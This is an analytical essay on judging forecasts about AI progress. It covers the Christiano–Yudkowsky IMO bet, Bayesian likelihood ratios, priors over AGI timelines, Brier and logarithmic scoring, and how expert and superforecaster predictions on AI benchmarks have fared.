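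Yudkowsky did not predict the gold medal, since he gave it a probability of only 16 per cent. One reader of Christiano's post gave 30 per cent, based on little more than intuition. The result favours that reader over Yudkowsky by almost as much as it favours Yudkowsky over Christiano.

Christiano first wrote that people who had given the two men equal weight should now give Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter objected that this was far too strong, because neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. He replied that the result compared forecasts each man had made in a few hours, whereas people wanted to know whose model of AI was right. If careful work would have led Christiano's model to 12 per cent and Yudkowsky's to 15, the ratio between the models would be only 1.25, compared with 2 for the published numbers.

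He did plan to change his forecasts. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25 per cent to 40, which would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. He also thought he might go from 30 to 50 per cent on a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable. Because he wrote these figures down three years early, it was difficult for him to decide afterwards that the medal had meant nothing.

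Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained on the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* how he would decide whether he had lost. The system had to exist before the contest, keep to the time limits and get no partial credit, and its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He also noticed that Yudkowsky had described a slightly different event, the capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano thought he would have given about 10 per cent if companies had been allowed until then to attempt that year's problems, which would make the ratio 1.6.

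Christiano admitted in the same statement that he had probably overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well, and that wanting to be consistent with his first, more extreme guess had helped keep his number low. But he put more weight on the pace of public progress in AI mathematics, which had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. After the contest, a commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

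Some of the result was luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. A gold medal was therefore about as likely whether or not the new models were much better than those of a few months earlier, so it is weak evidence that they were. Yudkowsky's bit of evidence still stands, because he and Christiano made their forecasts in 2021, and much of what Christiano thought unlikely was that AI would already be able to solve such problems by the summer of 2025. Christiano had also allowed for luck, since he expected that one of the four contests would probably be easy for machines.

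*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the outcome less than clear-cut because Christiano's main doubt was about the hardest problem, which no AI solved. Christiano deserves some credit for that. But Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so we can't calculate a ratio between their forecasts for it, and Christiano did give a probability for gold.

### Cournot's principle

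Hardly anyone would say that the gold medal refuted Christiano's 8 per cent forecast, but almost everyone would if he had said one in a million. Antoine Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician and economist, wrote in 1843 that an event with a vanishingly small probability is physically impossible, like a heavy cone balancing on its tip. Under what philosophers now call Cournot's principle, we should treat a view as refuted for practical purposes if it gives a very small probability to an event specified in advance and the event happens. Popper accepted that no result can strictly contradict a probability, but he also thought that scientists need a rule of this kind.

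The event has to be specified in advance because very improbable events happen all the time. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, and it would be absurd to conclude after every shuffle that somebody had cheated.

Bayes's rule shows why the principle works. Suppose we think there is only a 1 per cent chance that a forecaster has made a serious mistake in her reasoning. She gives an event a probability of one in a million, but if she is mistaken, its real probability is 10 per cent. The event is therefore 100,000 times more likely if she made a mistake than if she didn't, so if it happens, we should be 99.9 per cent sure that she made one. Now suppose instead that she says 6 per cent, and that the real probability is 50 per cent if she is mistaken. If the event happens, the chance that she made a mistake rises only from 1 per cent to about 8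 per cent.

It is hard to decide where to draw the line. Statisticians often use 5 per cent, which would put Christiano's forecasts about the hardest problem and about gold on opposite sides, although he gave one only about twice the probability of the other. That threshold also makes it too easy for critics to claim a refutation. A forecaster who correctly gives 5 per cent to each of 20 independent events still has a 64 per cent chance that at least one will happen. If the line and the forecasts are both at 1 per cent, the chance is 18 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it is 2 per cent.

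The French mathematician Émile Borel suggested a threshold of one in a million for events on a human scale. That would protect almost every AI forecaster from refutation, because few of them give a probability so low. For a single forecast about AI, 1 per cent seems a reasonable compromise. A critic who uses that threshold will wrongly condemn a sound forecast no more than one time in a hundred, and a forecaster who thinks something is close to impossible can still say so and be held to it. If a mistaken verdict would do a lot of harm, Rudner's argument is a reason to set the threshold lower. Critics should choose it before the result is known. They should also publish the likelihood ratio, because 0.9 per cent and 1.1 per cent are nearly the same forecast but fall on opposite sides of a 1 per cent threshold.

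### "Could" and "we expect"

This arithmetic requires a number, and many forecasters use words instead. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a reader at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

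Anthropic's "we expect" and "could" are nearly as vague, since Greenblatt thinks "could" might mean little more than 25 per cent. He found a stronger sentence in the company's submission to the White House, which said powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". He takes this to imply perhaps 80 per cent by January 2029, but points out that someone could believe that and still give only 25 per cent for early 2027. What a miss would show depends heavily on which number is used. The table compares Anthropic's view with Greenblatt's 6 per cent, again starting from even odds.

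| What Anthropic meant | Probability of its view if powerful AI does not arrive | Probability of its view if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 81% |
| 50% | 35% | 89% |
| 80% | 18% | 93% |

If Anthropic meant 80 per cent, a miss would be a serious blow. If it meant 25, a miss would hardly matter.

A forecaster who says "could" may be tempted to use both ends of this range, saying she only called the event possible if it doesn't happen and that she saw it coming if it does. Sceptics can do the same with "unlikely". A critic can prevent this by asking for a number before the deadline and using it whatever happens. If she refuses, the critic can publish a table like this one, but has to apply the same row to a miss as to a success. If "could" meant only that the probability was above zero, neither outcome counts for or against her.

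## Starting probabilities as a burden of proof

The earlier calculations with Bayes's rule assumed a reader who found two rival views equally credible. Few people start out that neutral about a forecast of world-changing AI, and many find it so outlandish that they would want exceptionally good arguments for it. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls this the "That's too wild" reaction. He had it himself at first, and he tries to quantify it.

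Karnofsky suggests that people who react this way usually have in mind a simple way of looking at a claim that makes it seem improbable. If a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, her listeners may think of all the other founders who said the same, and so give her claim a low prior. Her burden of proof is the evidence she needs to overcome that prior, such as facts that set her company apart.

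Under Bayes's rule, a forecaster's burden of proof is the likelihood ratio her evidence needs, which is the odds she wants her listeners to accept divided by the odds they start from. To bring them to 50 per cent, she needs a ratio of 999 if they start at a probability of 1 in 1,000, but only 4 if they start at 20 per cent.

The saying "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" means that the less probable a claim is at the start, the stronger the evidence it needs. Such evidence can look ordinary. A lottery ticket may have one chance in ten million of winning, yet its holder can believe she has won once she has checked the official results, because they would almost never show her number if she had lost. Karnofsky accepts the saying but argues that transformative AI within a few decades is a less extraordinary claim than it seems.

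He uses "transformative AI" to mean, roughly, AI that can automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave it more than a 10 per cent chance by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He then tested these figures against four reasons for starting with a much lower probability. He points out that he relied on his own organisation's research for three of them.

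### The most important century

Karnofsky also thinks that AI could make this century the most important in history. If transformative AI arrives, he sees at least an even chance that humans will soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least an even chance that whatever replaces them will be able to found a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Given a two-thirds chance that transformative AI arrives, the probability is at least about 33 per cent for the first outcome and 17 per cent for the second. He puts the chance that this is the most important century, in one sense or the other, at 15 to 30 per cent.

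A sceptic can answer that only one of a great many centuries can be the most important. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, the chance that a given century is the most important is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

Karnofsky replies that we already know this is an unusual century. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all the time before them, and programmable computers are less than a hundred years old. He thinks it reasonable to expect people to launch a galactic civilisation at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance. That is still a heavy burden, because he needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 176 to reach 15 per cent.

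But most AI forecasters don't have to meet this burden. AI could take over scientific research in this century and some later century could still matter more. A forecaster who predicts only that AI will take over research hasn't claimed that this century matters most, so critics should not hold her to the prior for that claim. For the same reason, good evidence that AI will automate research supports only part of Karnofsky's larger claim.

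He also objects to this kind of scepticism because somebody may really live in the most important century, and a rule that always led those people to deny it would be a bad rule. This is a good argument against refusing to look at evidence, but a weaker one against a low prior, which strong enough evidence can overturn.

### Seventy years without AGI

Sceptics often point out that researchers have tried and failed to build AGI for decades. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, worked out how much this should count in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field. Each year she learns only how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asks how likely she should think AGI is in the years ahead.

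Davidson starts with the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose a forecaster assumes that every year has the same chance of producing AGI, and in 1956 considers every value of that chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *n* years without AGI, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it arrives the next year. The forecaster has in effect counted one success and one failure before the first year of observation.

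By the end of 2021 there had been 65 years of failure, so the chance of another in 2022 was 66/67. The chance that all 15 years up to the end of 2036 would fail was 66/67 × 67/68 × … × 80/81. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 66/81. The chance of AGI by 2036 was therefore 15/81, or about 18.5 per cent. (Davidson made the calculation for a year earlier and got 20.)

He thinks this is much too high, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance in the first year of research and 91 per cent in the first ten. Anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in a year. His remedy is to start from a lower chance. If the chance in the first year was 1/*N*, and she is still as unsure about it as if she had seen one success, the chance of AGI in the next *m* years after *n* failures is:

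> *m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson's preferred value for *N* is 300, which gives 15/379, or about 4 per cent.

He reached 1 in 300 by looking at reference classes, which are groups of similar cases used to estimate a new one. He thought the most relevant class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for the bias from picking successes. On a cautious reading, this class suggested a 25 per cent chance of AGI within a century of work starting, which corresponds to 1 in 300 for the first year. He had better data on notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 each year, but they were a poorer comparison. He calls all these arguments fairly weak, and would accept anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

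If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 years of failure. The table repeats the calculation for that date.

| Years of failure | Period ahead | Laplace's rule | First-year chance of 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 15 years | 18.5% | 3.96% |
| 70 | 15 years | 17.4% | 3.91% |
| 70 | 10 years (to the end of 2036) | 12.3% | 2.6% |

Under Laplace's rule, five more years without AGI lower the chance of AGI in the following 15 years by about one percentage point. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, they lower it by about 0.05 points. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls further, but mainly because there is less time left.

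Seventy years of unsuccessful attempts to build AGI are a poor reason to think it very unlikely in the next 15 years. Someone who gives it a 1 per cent chance must have another reason, and in Davidson's framework it can only be that, before anyone started, AGI already looked likely to take many centuries. That may be right, but it is a claim about how hard AGI is, and the sceptic has to support it.

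Davidson's best guess was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, about twice the figure he got by counting only calendar years as attempts. The number of AI researchers and the computing power they use have grown quickly, so he also tried counting each 1 per cent increase in either as a separate attempt, which means more attempts in the coming years. He averaged the three methods, set aside some probability for AGI being impossible, and got a range from 1 to 18 per cent.

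Counting attempts in this way also makes recent failures more informative. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 per cent. That is a drop of more than two-fifths after less than a third of the forecast period.

Karnofsky has a lighter burden of proof with these starting points than one might expect. The last column shows the likelihood ratio he would need to move from Davidson's figures to his own.

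| AI arrives by | Davidson's prior | Karnofsky's estimate | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Karnofsky, because Davidson was forecasting AGI and AI might transform the world without it.

The obvious objection to this method is that it ignores what AI can already do. The woman in isolation would give the same answer whether today's best system could barely play draughts or could do most of a scientist's job. Davidson acknowledges that some people consider this the most important evidence, but he deliberately left it out to provide a starting point to which others could add it. Quoting his 8 per cent as a forecast without adding that evidence misuses the figure.

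Multiplying the probabilities of all the necessary steps can give a very different starting point. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) do this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They also set a high bar by requiring AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks for no more than a human would cost. Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, but small errors accumulate. Few people can tell a 60 per cent step from an 80 per cent one, yet ten steps at 60 per cent each give 0.6 per cent overall, while ten at 80 per cent give 11 per cent.

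### Economic growth

For about 200 years the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year. Karnofsky thinks that AI able to automate research could raise that to 100 per cent or more, which would double the economy at least once a year rather than every 23 years, as 3 per cent growth does. No country has seen growth like this, and growth in the richest economies was if anything slowing when he wrote. He considers this a reasonable argument for doubt, and it makes him particularly sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

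He answers that 200 years is a short stretch of history, and that its steady growth is the exception. Over thousands of years, growth has mostly sped up. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an Open Philanthropy study, found that if this long pattern resumed, growth would become explosive between 2043 and 2065.

That projection faces good objections, some of which Karnofsky gives in his notes. Economists dispute whether the old data show continuous acceleration or several separate eras, each faster than the last. The model fits the industrial revolution badly. It also assumes that richer societies can keep adding to the people or machines that produce new ideas, but richer people have recently been having fewer children. The projection shows that explosive growth isn't absurd, but not that it is likely.

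An argument from economic growth is also more relevant to AI's effect on the economy than to its capabilities. A system could be able to do a scientist's work years before factories, laws and customers adjusted to it, so a forecaster who predicts only capabilities can accept every growth figure the sceptic cites.

### "They said that last time"

The fourth reason for a low prior is that people have overhyped AI before. Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of the field and traced many of the old predictions to their sources. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After about 1973, few experts said they expected human-level AI fairly soon, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders.

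Some early forecasts were bad. The statistician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

Other famous examples are weaker than they look. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep the advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable, even getting Alan Turing's first name wrong by calling him "Ronald".

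The experts as a group were more cautious than these quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years and 32 per cent expected it in 20 to 50 years. The most common answer, given by 42 per cent, was more than 50 years, or after 2022.

We can't use this history of missed forecasts to judge whether 2030 or 2300 is the better forecast for AGI, because every forecast whose date has already passed would have failed either way. The misses can be evidence that the forecasters or their methods tended to be too optimistic. A critic who applies that lesson to a new forecast has to show that it resembles the old ones. Simon and Good had no measured trend in what machines could do, and a forecaster who has one may be making a different mistake or none.

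AI forecasts can also be too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists dates that AI researchers gave in a 2016 survey. They expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021, which was too soon. They didn't expect one to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, until 2051. That date looks decades too late now that AI systems have reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

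The available sample of old forecasts is also poor. When Muehlhauser wrote, the best-known collection contained 65 forecasts, about 70 per cent of them from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or one blogger's interviews. He warned against drawing strong conclusions from the collection.

Karnofsky concludes that past hype gives little reason to impose a massive burden of proof on careful estimates. That seems right for the period Muehlhauser studied, but that period ended in 2016. The essayist Freddie deBoer complains in *The Rage of the AI Guy* that even the stodgiest publications now push overheated claims about AI. If he is right, future historians may count the 2020s as a second peak of hype about human-level AI, larger than the first.

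Early critics of AI were most accurate when they explained what was wrong with the methods of the time. Muehlhauser expected to be unimpressed by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized AI research in 1965, but found that Dreyfus had been largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus sometimes wrote that a task was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with 1960s techniques, and that narrower claim has held up much better.

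### Two defaults

Many of these disputes come from a choice between two defaults, that things will stay as they are or that the measured trend will continue. Each default puts the burden of proof on those who favor the other, and Whately's rule about presumption cannot determine which to use.

The first default has generally worked well because most predicted upheavals don't happen. Someone who bet against all of them would usually win without knowing why any particular one would fail. The default also protects people from clever stories about the future, which are easier to invent than to check. But it works badly where things are already changing fast. Hardly any sceptics believe that the best AI models of 2028 will be the same as today's, so those who appeal to this default have to say which things they expect to stay the same.

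Scott Alexander argues for the second in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). Critics often respond to graphs of AI's rapid progress by saying that every exponential curve eventually flattens into an S-shape, or sigmoid. Alexander agrees but points out that this doesn't tell us when. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and they kept falling. Official forecasters made the same mistake about solar power. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted a flattening curve to METR's measurements of AI, and the next model released departed from it. Alexander chose these examples to support his point, but he also gives one on the other side, the airspeed record, which climbed through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour.

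He recommends Lindy's law to people who know nothing about what drives a trend. The law says that a process will typically last about as long as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so it has lasted seven years and should have about an even chance of lasting seven more. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22 per cent.

This is almost the same calculation as Laplace's, and Davidson distrusts it for the same reason. We know that buildings usually last for years, so one that has stood for a month will probably stand for much longer than another month. What we know can also lower an estimate. A girl of twelve has grown every year of her life, but we don't expect her to grow for twelve more.

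The larger difficulty is choosing the reference class, the process to which the law is applied. AGI has been absent for 70 years, counting from 1956, so Lindy's law gives a chance of 15/(70 + 15), or 18 per cent, that this absence ends within the next 15. Rapid progress has lasted seven years, so the same law gives a chance of 7/(7 + 15), or 32 per cent, that it lasts another 15 years, and 7/(7 + 5), or 58 per cent, that it lasts another five. Someone who thinks that five more years of the trend would produce AGI should therefore put the chance of AGI within five years at 58 per cent or more, while someone who applies the law to AGI's absence would put it at 18 per cent within 15 years.

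No formula can settle which class is right, but the trend has the advantage of using more of what we know. Unlike the count of years since 1956, it reflects what AI systems can do. But the trend reaches AGI only on the extra assumption that five more years of progress would be enough. Lindy's law doesn't support that assumption, so the forecaster has to argue for it separately.

In 2021 even the trend was hard to establish. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky (2021) doubted that people could reliably extrapolate AI's capabilities, partly because they disagreed about which systems were impressive. METR's time horizon has since given people a way to measure the trend, though critics such as Witkin dispute how informative it is about real work.

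Since 2024, the second default has been much more accurate on measurable capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted results that hadn't been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up, driven by models trained to reason at length before they answer. People who expected progress to level off were wrong, and on those three measures even people who expected it to continue at its old pace were too cautious.

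The first default has done better on the largest claims. AI has not yet taken over research, and the world economy is nowhere near explosive growth. Two or three years is also a short test, because a trend can hold for that long and still slow down later.

The trend is the better starting point for forecasting a measured quantity over the next year or two, and anyone who expects it to break should say what will break it. Alexander reasonably asks such critics whether they have worked out how fast data centres and algorithms will improve and, if they haven't, why they don't use Lindy's law. A forecaster who predicts from a rising score that AI will be able to do all of a scientist's work has more to explain, because the graph doesn't measure that ability.

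## Judging forecasters by many forecasts

One missed forecast is weak evidence about a forecaster, but thirty forecasts can be strong evidence. This requires scoring them all by the same rule, because a critic who picks out the misses can make almost any forecaster look bad. Meteorologists have scored their forecasts this way for decades. Since 2021, several groups have collected enough forecasts about AI to do the same.

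### Scoring rules

Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed the best-known rule in 1950. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, averaged over all her forecasts:

> Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

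The logarithmic score is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. It penalises misplaced certainty much more harshly than Brier's rule does. Someone who gave a 1 per cent chance to an event that then happened gets 0.98 for that forecast under Brier's rule, where the worst possible score is 1, but 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. Someone who gave it no chance gets an infinite penalty, and their average stays infinite however good their later forecasts are.

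Suppose Ana and Ben each give probabilities for the same five events.

| Event | Happened? | Ana | Brier | Log | Ben | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 2 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 0.51 | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 0.51 | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 5 | No | 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 | 95% | 0.9025 | 3.00 |
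| Average | | | 0.20 | 0.59 | | 0.18 | 0.64 |

Ana and Ben favoured the same outcome for each of the five events and were wrong only about the last. Ben has the better Brier score because he was more confident about the four he got right, but Ana has the better logarithmic score because Ben gave the last result only a 5 per cent chance. The difference between their total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio used in Bayes's rule. Ben's total is 0.24 higher than Ana's, so the five results together give a likelihood ratio of e^0.24, or about 1.27, in Ana's favour.

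Under either rule, a forecaster can expect to do best by stating what she believes. If she thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.21. It worsens to 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100 per cent, and to 0.25 if she hedges to 50 per cent.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Ana and Ben each picked the likelier result correctly 80 per cent of the time. Ana had given her picks 60 per cent, so she was underconfident in these five forecasts, while Ben had given his 95 per cent and was overconfident. Someone who had given 80 per cent every time would have beaten both of them, with a Brier score of 0.16 and a logarithmic score of 0.50. But five forecasts are too few to show that Ben is generally overconfident. Even if each of his picks really had a 95 per cent chance of being right, he would still get at least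 one of five wrong 23 per cent of the time.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. The scoring rules give better scores to a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones. But easy questions also produce good scores, so comparing two people's scores is fair only if they answered the same questions.

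### Passing a test without knowing anything

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test in the long run, even if an opponent chooses the weather to make her fail. She has to pick her forecasts partly at random. If she followed a fixed rule, the opponent could work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever she put the chance of rain below 50 per cent, and keep the day dry otherwise.

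The game theorist Sergiu Hart found a short proof that a forecaster can be close to calibrated whatever plan her opponent uses to decide when it rains. If the opponent had to reveal his plan first, including how he would randomise, she could announce each day's true chance of rain, rounded to the nearest percentage point, and over enough days she would be close to calibrated. John von Neumann proved that in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it makes no difference who reveals a plan first, provided both can randomise. So she must have a random method of forecasting that works against every plan, and she can use it without seeing his. One such method sometimes chooses at random between two neighbouring numbers. For example, it chooses between 40 and 41 if it has rained more than 40 per cent of the time after she said "40" and less than 41 per cent of the time after she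 said "41".

Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni extended the worry to refutation in "Falsifiability" (2011). They imagine a client who pays an expert for a falsifiable theory and fines him if the data contradict it. An expert who knows nothing can take the job with almost no risk of a fine. Ten yes-or-no results can come out in 1,024 sequences. He picks one at random and declares it impossible. His theory is falsifiable, and whatever the results, the chance that they contradict it is 1 in 1,024. To keep the theory falsifiable as more data arrive, he rules out longer and longer sequences in the same way, and his total risk stays small.

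Sandroni showed in 2003 that the client can't solve this problem over a fixed period by demanding a theory that rules out more. If a test almost always passes an expert who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are, then von Neumann's theorem applies as before, and an ignorant expert has a random strategy that almost always passes too.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein replied in 2008 that a client can do much better by comparing two experts. After each result, the client divides the probability the second expert gave it by the probability the first expert gave it, and keeps a running product of these ratios. Suppose the first expert knows the true probabilities. If the true chance of rain is *p* and the second expert says *r*, the ratio is *r*/*p* with probability *p* and (1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*) with probability 1 − *p*, so its average is *r* + (1 − *r*), or 1. The second expert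 therefore can't expect to gain, and the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. He also tends to lose ground whenever his forecast clearly differs from hers. So either he falls far behind, or his forecasts are almost the same as hers nearly all the time and it hardly matters which expert the client hires.

This guarantee requires one expert to know the true probabilities, and nobody knows them for AI. If both experts are wrong, the comparison favours whichever was less wrong on the questions asked. AI forecasters are also unlikely to be randomising their forecasts to fool a calibration test, which would take far more forecasts than most of them ever make. The more practical danger is a forecaster who, like Olszewski and Sandroni's expert, passes the test by ruling out almost nothing. A pundit who makes thirty safe predictions a year will have an excellent record, and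 the way to expose him is to put the same questions to a rival.

### The record on benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned from professional forecasters. They estimated the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks in the following years.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
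|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Recognising actions in video clips | 73.0% | 75.3% |

The forecasters had not expected a score of 50 per cent on MATH until 2025. They were nearly right about video and slightly too optimistic about altered images, so they did not underestimate AI in every area.

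A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting mostly political events. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of their questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

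| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters especially, but overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. General skepticism about technological change therefore doesn't explain their mistakes about AI.

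Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, however, they didn't beat the simple methods of assuming nothing would change or extending the current trend. These methods were hard to beat because many of the questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend either.

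People who follow AI closely were better at forecasting benchmark results. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking readers to make forecasts about AI for 2025, and 421 took part. Most were early in their careers, and half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
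|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

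The figures of 71.7 and 24 per cent come from o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open, and some people answered before seeing those figures. The revenue figure was also out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024, but even tripling that would have given only $19 billion.

The same people gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models, and those forecasts can be scored. Their median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives the medians a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent each time. Three questions are too few to show that they forecast badly. A fourth question, about persuasion, cannot be resolved because OpenAI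 stopped rating it.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third of the 421 despite a large error on revenue. Reviewing her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had also forecast industry revenue of about $17 billion, which was too low by almost half.

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, LEAP (Longitudinal Expert AI Panel), puts questions to experts, superforecasters and the public. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined it in August 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed how the panel and he himself had done by October 2026:

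- Most of the panel expected AI to reach a time horizon of three hours, at 80 per cent success, by the end of 2026. It did so in April.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They passed $100 billion by July.
- Todd forecast 32 per cent on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was higher than most. AI had reached 40 per cent a year early, and by September 2026 it was at 94.
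- He forecast 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, for the same date, well above the averages for all three groups. AI was at 53 per cent by the end of 2025.
- Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

Three of the five results fell inside the ranges Todd gave, and two were far above them. If he meant each range to have an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about 26 per cent of the time. His ranges may therefore have been reasonable, even though his central forecasts were low.

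An interim review like Todd's can identify underestimates sooner than overestimates. Once AI passes a forecast for December, we know the forecast was too low, but we can't tell that a forecast was too high until December is over. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies may turn out to be too high. His review's title is also too sweeping. It fits the experts and superforecasters better than it fits the AI Digest respondents, who were close to right on most benchmarks, or Cotra, who was too high.

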